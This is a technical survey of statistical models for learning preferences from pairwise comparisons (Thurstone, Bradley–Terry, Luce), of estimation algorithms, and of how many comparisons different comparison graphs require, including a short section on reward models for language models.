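# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons: the classical theory, its sample complexity and its limits

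## Pairwise comparisons and the score models behind them

Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons means estimating how people value a set of options from their judgments about which of two is better. The options, called items, can be chess players, recipes, handwriting specimens or answers from a language model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied the problem for chess in the late 1920s, around the time psychologists took it up to measure qualities they had no instrument for. The resulting theory gives each item a numerical score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the probability that one item beats the other.

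### Why ask for a comparison

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores. Someone who gives one soup a 4 and another a 2 has ranked them and also indicated how far apart they are, but that distance means something only if a 4 stands for the same quality across soups and tasters. The statistician Ralph Bradley, who wrote *Paired Comparisons* (1982), came to the subject from food testing, where taste and smell have no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly. Offering only two samples at a time keeps the judgment easy and the fatigue low.

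Pukdee and colleagues write each comparison as a triplet (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the context, y⁺ the winner and y⁻ the loser. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives an example from language model training. An annotator sees two answers to a prompt, one that reads "Paris" and another that also mentions the Eiffel Tower and the year the city became the capital, and picks the longer one. The prompt is the context. In a taste test or a chess league the context stays the same, so the record is just a winner and a loser.

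A record of pairwise comparisons contains ordinal information, meaning which option is better, but not cardinal information, which includes by how much. Some questionnaires also ask for the strength of a preference, and annotators for early versions of the language model Claude marked theirs on an eight-point scale. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Without the grades, any cardinal information has to come from another source, which in the classical models is the judges' inconsistency.

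### Utility plus noise

A perfectly consistent judge never prefers both A to B and B to A, and if she prefers neither A to B nor B to C, she does not prefer A to C either. Economists have long known that such preferences over a finite set of options amount to ranking the options by a utility function. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) starts from this result. The utility function is only ordinal, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe her choices exactly as well as 300, 2 and 1.

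Real judges waver. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one person, shown the same pair twice, may give different answers. He concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Random utility models turn this idea into mathematics. Item i has a fixed utility uᵢ, each act of judging adds a random error εᵢ, and the item with the larger sum wins:

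P(i beats j) = P(uᵢ + εᵢ > uⱼ + εⱼ) = P(εⱼ − εᵢ < uᵢ − uⱼ)

The win rate therefore depends on the utilities only through their difference. The distribution of the noise, which a modeller has to assume, determines how fast the win rate rises from 50% towards 100% as that difference grows. The scores sᵢ are the model's values for the utilities under that assumption.

Thurstone used Gaussian noise. His general law let every item have its own spread of errors and let the two errors in a comparison move together, since a judge in a generous mood may think better of both handwriting specimens at once. With a separate correlation for every pair, however, the unknowns outnumber the equations. His simplest version, Case V, gives all items the same spread σ and sets the correlation to zero. The difference of two such errors is again Gaussian, with standard deviation √2σ, so that

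P(i beats j) = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / √2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Thurstone did not claim to have found a bell curve in anyone's head. He defined the psychological scale as the spacing of items that makes the fluctuations normal, and he suggested that other researchers try other shapes and see whether they fitted better.

Gumbel noise leads to the other standard model. The Gumbel distribution is a skewed bell curve that arises as the limit when one takes the largest of many random quantities, whereas averaging them leads to the Gaussian. Its standard form gives the error a chance exp(−e^(−x)) of falling below x. Write wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) for the strength of item i. The perceived value of item i then falls below x with probability exp(−wᵢe^(−x)). To find the chance that i wins, take each value x that i might reach, multiply its density by the chance that j falls below it, and add up:

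P(i beats j) = ∫ exp(−wⱼe^(−x)) · wᵢe^(−x) exp(−wᵢe^(−x)) dx = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

The last step works because the two exponentials combine into one with strength wᵢ + wⱼ. Dividing top and bottom by wᵢ gives the same formula in scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Bradley and his colleague Milton Terry published it in 1952, without knowing that Zermelo had found it first. They extended the arithmetic of a two-way choice to many items, rather than deriving the model from noise. The Gumbel derivation came later, and Yellott (1977) credits it to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

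The choice between the two models rarely matters much, because their fits to the same data are usually very similar (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Bradley preferred his own mainly because statisticians had built more extensions of it. Yellott proved that Gumbel noise is not the only kind that produces Bradley–Terry win rates for pairs, so pairwise data cannot fully identify the noise, however many comparisons are collected. The Gumbel becomes the unique candidate only when people also choose among three items at once.

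### A worked example and its comparison graph

A taste test that Otto Dykstra published in 1960, and that Bradley reanalyses, illustrates the model. Tasters compared four variants of one product, two at a time. The fitted strengths, scaled to add up to one, are 0.108 for variant 1, 0.519 for variant 2, 0.229 for variant 3 and 0.143 for variant 4. Applying the formula wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ) to these strengths gives the last column of the table.

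| Pair | Comparisons | Observed win rate | Bradley–Terry win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 140 | 80% | 83% |
| 3 over 1 | 54 | 72% | 68% |
| 4 over 1 | 57 | 60% | 57% |
| 2 over 3 | 63 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 over 4 | 58 | 81% | 78% |
| 3 over 4 | 0 | none | 62% |

The modelled rates are within about four percentage points of the observed ones, and Bradley's formal test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model. No taster compared variants 3 and 4 (bottom row), but the model can still predict that 3 would win 62% of the time, because tasters had compared both with variants 1 and 2.

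That inference depends on the comparison graph, whose nodes are the items and whose edges join each pair that tasters compared. Here the graph lacks one edge but is still connected, meaning that a path leads from any variant to any other. If half the tasters had compared only 1 with 2 and the other half only 3 with 4, the graph would have two disconnected parts, and we could not learn whether 3 was better than 1, however many comparisons they made.

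The Bradley–Terry model's advantage is that it has fewer unknowns than a model with a separate win rate for each pair. For four items it has three instead of six, and for 100 items it has 99 instead of 4,950. This reduction helps only if one score per item is enough to describe the preferences, which is false when they are cyclic, such as when A is usually preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Luce's choice axiom

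The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from a condition on choices, with no mention of noise. Let T be a full menu, S a smaller menu from it, and p_S(i) the chance that someone offered S chooses i. Luce's choice axiom states that

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / (sum of p_T(k) over all k in S).

When some options are removed from the menu, the probabilities of the remaining ones all increase by the same factor. Suppose a customer offered coffee, tea and milk chooses coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%. Without milk, coffee rises to 62.5% and tea to 37.5%. The odds of coffee over tea are five to three on both menus.

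Hamilton and colleagues show that choices satisfy Luce's choice axiom exactly when each item has a positive strength wᵢ and people choose it from any menu with probability wᵢ divided by the total strength of the items on that menu. The odds between two items are then wᵢ/wⱼ, whatever else is on the menu. When the menu has only two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which is why many papers call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

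The axiom is a strong claim about people, and Luce defended it for simple decisions rather than for complex ones in which a chooser first sorts the options into groups. Yellott found a weaker condition that can replace it. If a customer who may take one drink is offered ten identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk instead of one of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. Within Thurstone's framework of independent, identically distributed errors, this condition forces the noise to be Gumbel, which implies the full axiom.

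### What a score means

Scores of 1 and 0 give the stronger item a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and so do scores of 6 and 5. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between scores or the predictions, so the data can't distinguish a set of scores from its shifted copies. Researchers pick one by convention, for instance by setting one item's score to zero. In the taste test, Bradley made the strengths add up to one, which also selects a single set of scores.

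The zero point is thus arbitrary, and the unit comes from the assumed noise. Scores of 10 and 0 also give 73% if the errors are ten times as wide. Under Thurstone's Case V, with a standard deviation of one for each item's error, scores of 1 and 0 give 76%. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called the unit of his law "frankly subjective". In chess's Elo ratings, a 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, so a 73% favourite leads by about 174 points. None of these units is more correct than the others.

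The noise sets the unit of the scores and also makes it possible to infer the distances between them. A judge who never errs would pick the better item every time, however small the difference, so her answers would reveal only the order. Random utility models extract cardinal scores from ordinal answers by treating disagreement as a sign of closeness. If an item wins only 55% of the time, the two must be close. This inference is valid only if the assumption about noise is right. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives a counterexample with three specimens. B beats A in 71% of judgments and C beats B in 71%, yet the two distances on the scale are unequal, because judges are less certain about some specimens than about others. A model that assumes equal noise would estimate equal distances.

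A score gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer one option to the other, which may not match how much they would gain from getting the one they prefer. Nearly every reader will prefer an answer without a glaring typo to the same answer with one. But readers may split almost evenly between a correct answer and one with a subtle mistake about a drug dose, even though that mistake matters far more.

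### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models now use this model to turn human judgments into a training signal. The context is a prompt, the items are possible responses, and the score is called the reward. Since nobody can list all possible responses in advance, a neural network r(x, y) computes the reward of response y to prompt x. For each triplet, training reduces −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function. This raises the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. In the standard procedure, as Pukdee and colleagues describe it, developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model favor responses with high reward, although some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. The zero point of the rewards is still arbitrary, and it can differ between prompts because each comparison is between two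 responses to the same prompt.

### Three aims and what they cost

A food company may want only the best item, while a chess federation wants the full ranking. A developer who trains a language model on rewards wants the scores themselves, since the size of a reward affects the training. The same data can be good for one aim and bad for another. In the taste test, variant 2 beat each of its three rivals at least 73% of the time, so it is almost certainly the best item. The order of variants 1 and 4 is less certain, because the 57 direct comparisons between them split 34 to 23. As for the scores, Bradley's 95% confidence interval for the strength of variant 1 runs from 0.080 to 0.137, which is wide for an experiment with 372 comparisons.

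Pukdee and colleagues show that a learner ranks two items correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap between their scores is smaller than the gap itself. Items with close scores therefore need more accurate estimates than items with scores far apart. To test this on artificial data with 16 items, they created a second set of true scores that kept the original order but was evenly spaced, which widened the narrowest gaps. They then trained the same kind of network on comparisons from each set. The evenly spaced scores led to clearly more accurate rankings when there were few comparisons, but the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

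The sample complexity of a problem is the number of comparisons a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. It is defined only for a given aim and measure of error, such as the average squared error of the scores or the chance of misidentifying the best item. It also depends on the comparison graph and on how close the true scores are to each other.

Theorists also want to know whether a better method could reach the same accuracy with fewer comparisons. For a given number of comparisons and class of problems, such as all sets of scores between −1 and 1, they consider each method's largest expected error over the class. The smallest value of this error that any method can guarantee is the minimax error, and the minimax rate describes how it falls as the number of comparisons grows. Proving the rate requires showing both that some method achieves it and that no method can beat it.

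## Computing scores from comparison data

The simplest score for an item is the share of its comparisons that it won, but this ignores the strength of its opponents. In one-day international cricket in 2012, England and Scotland both won 60% of their matches. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) applied two methods that take opponents into account, and both ranked England first and Scotland seventh among 16 teams. One method was maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed results most probable and is the standard way to fit the Bradley–Terry model.

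### The likelihood and its single peak

Let nᵢⱼ be the number of times item i beat item j. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of the whole record is a product of Bradley–Terry win rates, one for each comparison. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over all ordered pairs:

ℓ(s) = −Σ nᵢⱼ log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one. Each comparison contributes log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual winner. As the winner's lead in score grows, this contribution rises with slope 1 − p, and the slope changes at the rate −p(1 − p), which is always negative. The contribution is therefore concave in the lead. Because the lead is a linear function of the scores, each contribution is also concave in the scores, and a sum of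 concave functions is concave.

Now move all the scores at once, with item i changing at speed vᵢ. Write Nᵢⱼ for the total number of comparisons between i and j, and pᵢⱼ for the modelled win rate. The curvature of ℓ in that direction is

−Σ Nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

with each pair counted once. It is zero only if the two items in every compared pair move at the same speed. On a connected comparison graph, this means that all the scores shift together, which changes no prediction. Once we fix one score at zero, there can therefore be at most one peak. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves that the graph has to be connected for this to hold.

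### Ford's condition and the undefeated item

The likelihood may also have no peak. If A beats B five times out of five, a score gap of 2 gives this record a probability of 53%, and a gap of 5 gives it 97%. Every increase in the gap raises this probability, so there is no finite maximum likelihood estimate. The same happens when a group is undefeated by the rest, because doubling every strength in the group always raises the likelihood.

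In 1957 L. R. Ford Jr. stated the condition that rules this out. However we split the items into two nonempty groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique finite maximum. The condition is stricter than requiring a connected graph, because it also depends on who won.

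Real data often violate this condition. Hunter used data from the 2002 NASCAR season to fit a version of the model for rankings of many competitors. He had to remove four of the 87 drivers because they had finished last in every race they entered.

Ford's condition depends on the results, so we can check it only after collecting the data. Bong and Rinaldo found a way to predict from the comparison graph and the true scores when it will probably hold. For example, if every pair of n items is compared equally often, the probability that the condition fails goes to zero as n grows, as long as the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest grows more slowly than n/log n.

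The usual fix is regularisation, which mildly favours moderate scores. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, starts by assuming that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving each item two imaginary comparisons with an opponent of strength 1, one won and one lost. Chains of wins through this opponent now connect every item to every other, so Ford's condition holds. In the five–nil example, the estimated strengths become 3 for A and 1/3 for B. The gap between their scores is log 9, or about 2.20, and A's predicted win rate is 90% instead of 100%.

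Regularisation also helps when the maximum exists but is based on very little data. The NASCAR driver P. J. Jones entered one race and finished fourth. Hunter's unregularised fit gave him a score of 4.15, compared with 2.08 for Mark Martin, who drove in all 36 races. When Negahban and colleagues penalised large squared scores, Martin came first and Jones fell to 23rd. The penalty introduces some bias, since an exceptional newcomer will also start with a score close to the average.

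### Three items by hand

At the peak of the likelihood, the slope with respect to each score is zero. Differentiating ℓ turns this into a simple rule, with wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) for the strength of item i:

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ = Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

The left side is the number of comparisons that item i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. The maximum likelihood scores make the two sides equal for every item.

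Suppose that A beats B 3–1, B beats C 3–1, and A never meets C. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 satisfy the rule. With these strengths, A should win three of its four comparisons with B, and B should win one against A and three against C, which matches the results. The difference in log strength is log 3, or about 1.10, between A and B and again between B and C. A therefore leads C by about 2.20 and should beat it 90% of the time.

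Now let A and C meet four times, with A winning 3–1. A has six wins in total, B has four and C has two. The data look the same if we swap A with C and wins with losses, so the two neighbouring gaps must be equal. Call each one g. A's six wins then require

4σ(g) + 4σ(2g) = 6,

where σ is the logistic function. The solution is g ≈ 0.76. A's lead over C has fallen from 2.20 to 1.51, even though A won their series, because the model had expected A to do better than 3–1.

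No set of scores can reproduce all three results. If both neighbouring gaps are log 3, the gap between A and C must be 2 log 3, but the 3–1 result between A and C corresponds to a gap of only log 3. Maximum likelihood gives a compromise, with predicted win rates of 68% for the neighbouring pairs and 82% for A over C. With so few comparisons, this mismatch is no reason to reject the model. If A's true win rate against C were 90%, a 3–1 result would occur 29% of the time.

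### Zermelo's update and a faster one

With more items, the equations usually have no closed-form solution. Zermelo's method in 1929 was to isolate the wᵢ in the numerator and use the current strengths everywhere else:

new wᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ) / (Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ))

The algorithm starts from any positive strengths and repeats the update until the strengths stop changing. Hunter shows that each step maximises a simpler function, which equals the log-likelihood at the current estimate and lies below it elsewhere. Raising the simpler function therefore raises the likelihood. Under Ford's condition, the updates converge to the unique maximum from any starting point.

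Zermelo's update can be slow, and Newman found a quicker one by grouping the terms of the same equation differently:

new wᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ wⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)) / (Σⱼ nⱼᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ))

The numerator contains only the item's wins and the denominator only its losses. In the first three-item example, where A and C never met, starting with all strengths equal to 1 and updating A, B and C in turn gives 3, 1.8 and 0.6 after one pass and 5.4, 1.8 and 0.6 after two. The strengths after two passes are already in the correct ratio of 9 to 3 to 1, which gives A a 90% predicted win rate against C. Two passes of Zermelo's update give only 83%.

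Newman counted how many passes each method needed before every item's chance of beating an average opponent was within one millionth of its final value. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Passes, Zermelo | Passes, Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated games | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,270 | 12 |
| Faces judged by age | 9,097 | 247,531 | 911 | 22 |
| Dominance among captive wolves | 15 | 10,382 | 2,410 | 145 |
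| American football plays | 32 | 35,741 | 49 | 15 |

The gain ranges from a factor of 3 to a factor of 100. The number of items predicts difficulty poorly, since the data on 15 wolves took longest. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends Newman's approach to comparisons among more than two items and reports speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times.

The speed of Newman's method depends on updating one item at a time. Suppose A has beaten B 3–1 and both strengths start at 1. Newman's formula sets A to three times B's strength and B to a third of A's. If we update both at once, they alternate forever between 3 and 1/3 and the starting values of 1 and 1. If we update A first and then B, they become 3 and 1, which is correct. In *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, Han, Lu and Xu (2026) analysed the general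 case and found that simultaneous updates can fail to converge, while one-at-a-time updates always converge once they are close enough to the solution. Rewriting the method to update all the items in parallel could therefore remove the benefit entirely.

Regularisation can slow both methods down. Fitting the wolf data with the imaginary comparisons included took 49,200 passes of Zermelo's update and 2,200 of Newman's. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, proved that Zermelo's update can become arbitrarily slow as the regularisation gets weaker. This is likely because the real comparisons leave the overall level of the scores arbitrary, so only the regularisation pulls it towards a particular value, and weak regularisation pulls it only slightly.

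Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood to choose each step, needs fewer steps, but each one requires inverting a matrix, and the work grows with the cube of the number of items. On the NASCAR data, Hunter's version of Zermelo's update took 26 passes and 0.22 million arithmetic operations, while Newton's method took 10 steps and 14.45 million operations. On four of those 10 steps, Hunter had to use the Zermelo update instead because Newton's step would have lowered the likelihood.

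### Rank Centrality

Rank Centrality, the algorithm that Negahban and colleagues proposed, finds the strengths without maximising a likelihood. It uses a random walk on the comparison graph that drifts from losers towards winners:

1. For each compared pair, calculate the fraction of comparisons that each item won.
2. Find the item with the most opponents and call that number d.
3. From item i, move to opponent j with probability equal to the fraction that j won against i, divided by d. Otherwise stay at i.
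4. Repeat, and find the share of time that the walk spends at each item in the long run.

These shares are the estimated strengths, and their logarithms are the scores. Dividing by d keeps the total probability of leaving an item at or below one.

To see why the shares match the strengths, suppose there is enough data for the observed fractions to equal the Bradley–Terry win rates. The walk then moves from i to j with probability wⱼ / (d(wᵢ + wⱼ)). If it visits items in proportion to their strengths, the traffic from i to j is proportional to

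wᵢ · wⱼ / (d(wᵢ + wⱼ)).

Swapping i and j leaves this expression unchanged, so equal traffic flows in both directions and the shares stay constant. On a connected graph, these are the only shares that stay constant. A computer can find them without simulating the walk, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix of transition probabilities.

In the first three-item example, the walk spends 9/13 of its time at A, 3/13 at B and 1/13 at C, which exactly matches maximum likelihood. When A also beats C 3–1, the shares become 21/35, 9/35 and 5/35, and the two methods give different predictions.

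| Pair | Observed | Maximum likelihood | Rank Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 68% | 70% |
| B over C | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| A over C | 75% | 82% | 81% |

Rank Centrality makes the gap between A and B larger than the gap between B and C (0.85 against 0.59), although the data give no reason for the two gaps to differ. The two methods agree when the observed fractions fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, but they resolve contradictions differently.

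Interpreting either method's output as strengths requires assuming the Bradley–Terry model, and both methods need Ford's condition for every score to be finite. The walk can never leave an undefeated item once it arrives, so it ends up spending all its time there and none at the item's defeated rivals. Adding a few imaginary wins to both sides of each compared pair fixes this. In its basic form, Rank Centrality uses only the fraction of wins, so a 3–1 result counts as much as a 300–100 result, whereas maximum likelihood gives the longer series a hundred times the weight. This difference disappears if all compared pairs meet equally often, which Negahban and colleagues assumed to simplify their analysis.

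In their simulations with 400 items, the two methods had almost the same errors. Rank Centrality ran about ten times faster, but they compared it with a basic gradient method whose step size they had not tuned. The test also came a decade before Newman's update, so it doesn't show which approach is faster now. Maximum likelihood has the further advantage that it extends easily to scores computed from an item's features, as in reward models.

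### Choice probabilities for every menu

Small errors in estimated strengths can produce large errors in predicted choices. Suppose that three films have true strengths of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and that the estimates are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. No estimate is off by more than 0.005, yet for a viewer choosing between the second and third films, the model predicts a 75% chance of the second when the true chance is 50%. In *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time*, Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for the stricter goal of accurate choice probabilities for every possible menu, such as a streaming service's row of action films or its row of new releases.

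The multinomial logit in their title is another name for the model that follows from Luce's choice axiom. A query shows one menu and returns one random choice from it. Menus can be any size, but their algorithms use only pairs. For n items, the algorithms need on the order of (n log n)/ε² comparisons to bring the total error in the choice probabilities below ε on every menu, and the computing time is proportional to that number. They also prove that larger menus could not reduce the number of queries by more than a constant factor.

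The method is adaptive, meaning it uses earlier answers to choose the next pair to compare. It first sorts the items roughly and groups those of similar strength. It then picks a reference item in each group, estimates how the other members compare with it, and links the reference items. An estimate that passes through several links accumulates their errors, so the algorithm keeps the chains short wherever accuracy matters. If one item would almost never lose to another, the exact ratio of their scores hardly affects the choice probabilities for any menu, so the algorithm doesn't use comparisons to estimate it.

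The new result does not make Zermelo's update, Newman's update and Rank Centrality obsolete, because they work with whatever data they receive. A learner that must choose all its comparisons in advance needs at least on the order of n² log n of them to reach the stricter goal. The difficult case is a set of closely matched pairs of items, with enormous differences in strength between pairs. Only comparisons within a pair are informative, and the pairs are not known in advance.

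## How many comparisons are needed when the pairs are fixed in advance

The n² log n figure applies to making accurate predictions for every menu, even when some items are enormously stronger than others. Estimating scores well when they lie in a fixed range takes far fewer comparisons, roughly in proportion to the number of items, if the pairs are well chosen. With a poor choice of pairs among 100 items, the same accuracy can take 99 times as many comparisons.

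### The floor for random pairs

Suppose a researcher draws N pairs at random from n items. Any one comparison misses a given item with probability 1 − 2/n, so on average about n·e^(−2N/n) items never appear. That number falls to one when N reaches ½ n ln n, which is about 230 comparisons for 100 items. Doubling N to 460 lowers it to about 0.01.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) call this lower limit a fundamental requirement in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, because no method can rank an item that never appears in a comparison. A large random comparison graph almost certainly has an isolated item below the limit, and is almost certainly connected a constant factor above it.

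The logarithm comes from drawing pairs at random. A planned schedule can connect 100 items with only 99 comparisons. A connected graph makes it possible to estimate all the scores on one scale, but some connected graphs give much more accurate estimates than others.

### The graph Laplacian

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved minimax bounds for any connected graph that the researcher fixes in advance. The bounds use the graph Laplacian, a matrix L with one row and one column per item. The diagonal entry Lᵢᵢ is the share of comparisons that involve item i, and the entry Lᵢⱼ is minus the share that pit i against j. For any list v of one number per item,

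vᵀLv = (1/N) Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all N comparisons.

If v is the vector of errors in a set of estimated scores, then vᵀLv is the average squared error in the score differences that the schedule tests. When this average is tiny but the errors are large, the estimated scores predict almost the same results as the true ones, so the data are little help in distinguishing them.

Adding the same error to every score is harmless and makes vᵀLv exactly zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the lowest value that vᵀLv can take when the errors average zero and their squares sum to one. It therefore measures how well the comparisons can detect the harmful error that is hardest to detect. When all scores are nearly equal, the log-likelihood has curvature −(N/4)vᵀLv in the direction v. The variance of a maximum likelihood estimate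 is roughly one over the size of the curvature, so in the worst direction it is about 4/(Nλ₂).

Graph theorists call λ₂ the algebraic connectivity. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, explain that bottlenecks make it small. If only a few comparisons link two large groups, the estimated scores in one group can all be too high by the same amount, and the error can be detected only from those few comparisons.

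For scores between −B and B and a large enough N, the bounds on the expected total squared error are

c₁ n²/N ≤ minimax error ≤ c₂ n/(λ₂N),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on B and the noise but not on the graph, n or N. Maximum likelihood achieves the upper bound if it restricts its search to scores in the permitted range. The diagonal of L always adds up to 2, which means that λ₂ can be at most 2/(n − 1). When λ₂ is of that order, the two bounds match, and no other method or schedule could do better by more than a constant factor.

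Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos (2023), in *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons*, restate the upper bound as a sample complexity, with on the order of n/(λ₂ε²) comparisons sufficing to reduce the total squared error to ε². On a well-connected graph, reaching a typical error of δ per item then takes on the order of n/δ² comparisons. Doubling the number of items only doubles the number of comparisons needed, although it roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

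Comparing all pairs equally often meets this standard, but so do some much sparser schedules. If the compared pairs form an expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks, each item may need only a few opponents. Shah and colleagues recommend such graphs when only a small number of comparisons can be made, since comparing each pair of 100 items even once takes 4,950 comparisons.

The paper also compares pairwise choices with numerical ratings, which seem to contain more information per answer. The error depends on n and N in the same way for both, and only the constants differ, so the better method is the one with less noise per answer. This result assumes that the noise model is correct.

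### A chain of 100 items

Two schedules each use 49,500 comparisons to score 100 items whose true scores are nearly equal. The first compares each of the 4,950 pairs 10 times. The second arranges the items in a chain and compares each of the 99 neighbouring pairs 500 times. How accurately does each schedule measure the difference in score between the two items at the ends of the chain?

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes in detail an electrical analogy that makes it easy to calculate the variance of the estimated difference between two items' scores. Each compared pair is treated as a resistor with resistance 1/(Nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)), where Nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons and pᵢⱼ the win rate. In large samples, the variance equals the effective resistance between the two items, which is the resistance of a single resistor that could replace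 the whole network between them.

The analogy works because variances combine like resistances. If we estimate A's lead over C by adding independent estimates of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, their variances add, as resistances do in series. If we have two independent estimates of the same lead, the best weighted average has a precision (one over the variance) equal to the sum of their precisions, just as one over the resistance adds for resistors in parallel.

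With nearly equal scores, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so a pair with m comparisons has a resistance of 4/m. Each link in the chain has a resistance of 4/500 = 0.008, and 99 links in series give

99 × 0.008 = 0.792.

In the other schedule, each pair has a resistance of 4/10 = 0.4. Current can flow directly between the two end items or through any of the other 98, and each of these two-step routes has a resistance of 0.8. By symmetry, the 98 intermediate items all have the same voltage, so no current flows between them and we can ignore those links. The remaining routes are in parallel, so the effective resistance is

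1 / (1/0.4 + 98/0.8) = 1/125 = 0.008.

The variance for the chain is 99 times as large. Its standard error is 0.89, versus 0.089 when all pairs are compared. If the two end items are equal, an error of one standard error gives one of them a predicted win rate of 71% under the chain and 52% under the other schedule. The chain would need about 4.9 million comparisons to reach a standard error of 0.089.

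Even for neighbours, the chain is no more precise, and the estimated difference between two of them has a variance of 0.008 under both schedules. The chain compares them 500 times and the other schedule only 10 times, but the other schedule also compares them indirectly through other items. Shah and colleagues proved a more general result. If we measure the error only in the differences that a schedule tests directly, and average over its comparisons, the minimax rate is n/N for every connected graph. The shape of the graph matters when we want to estimate the differences between other pairs.

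The table gives the same calculation for two more schedules. The third column shows the variance for the worst-connected pair, relative to the variance when all pairs are compared.

| Schedule for 100 items | Pairs compared | Relative variance, worst pair | Growth of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 1 | n²/N |
| Star: one item meets all others | 99 | 2 | n²/N |
| Two groups of 50, joined by one pair | 2,451 | 27 | n³/N |
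| Chain | 99 | 99 | n³/N |

The star and the chain compare the same number of pairs, but any two items in the star are at most two steps apart. An organiser who can use only 99 different pairings should therefore pick one item and compare each of the others with it.

For the last two schedules, the bound based on λ₂ is too pessimistic. λ₂ is about 2,000 times smaller for the chain than for all pairs, so the upper bound allows a total squared error about 2,000 times as large. When scores are nearly equal and samples are large, the actual error is about 34 times as large. The bound is loose because it assumes that every pattern of errors is as hard to detect as the hardest one. Shah and colleagues suspected that the true error depends on all the eigenvalues, but their proof left a gap between n³/N and n⁴/N for these two graphs. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx,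 Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) uses resistances instead, and Bong and Rinaldo note that its method achieves the lower rate, n³/N.

Sometimes a researcher can only compare items that are close together, such as players from neighbouring towns. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, found conditions under which this does little harm, so that differences between distant items are almost as easy to measure as those between nearby ones. A chain fails because each item is compared with only one neighbour on each side. Bong and Rinaldo show that if each item is compared with its W nearest neighbours on both sides, λ₂ is on the order of W²/n³. For 100 items, going from one neighbour on each side to ten raises λ₂ about fortyfold.

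### Lopsided contests

So far we have assumed that the items are nearly equal. When one item is much stronger, we learn less from each comparison about the gap between their scores, because the result is nearly certain. The information in one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the favourite wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 for a 90% favourite and 0.0099 for a 99% favourite, so it takes about 25 contests with a 99% favourite to measure a score gap as precisely as one even contest would. In the electrical analogy, lopsided pairs have a high resistance.

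A wide range of scores therefore makes estimation harder. Shah and colleagues proved that without any limit on the range, no method can guarantee a finite error, because an item that has won every comparison might be ahead by 5 or by 50. Their upper bound accounts for this by treating every comparison as if it were between the strongest and weakest items allowed, which adds a factor that grows exponentially with B even if two such items are never compared.

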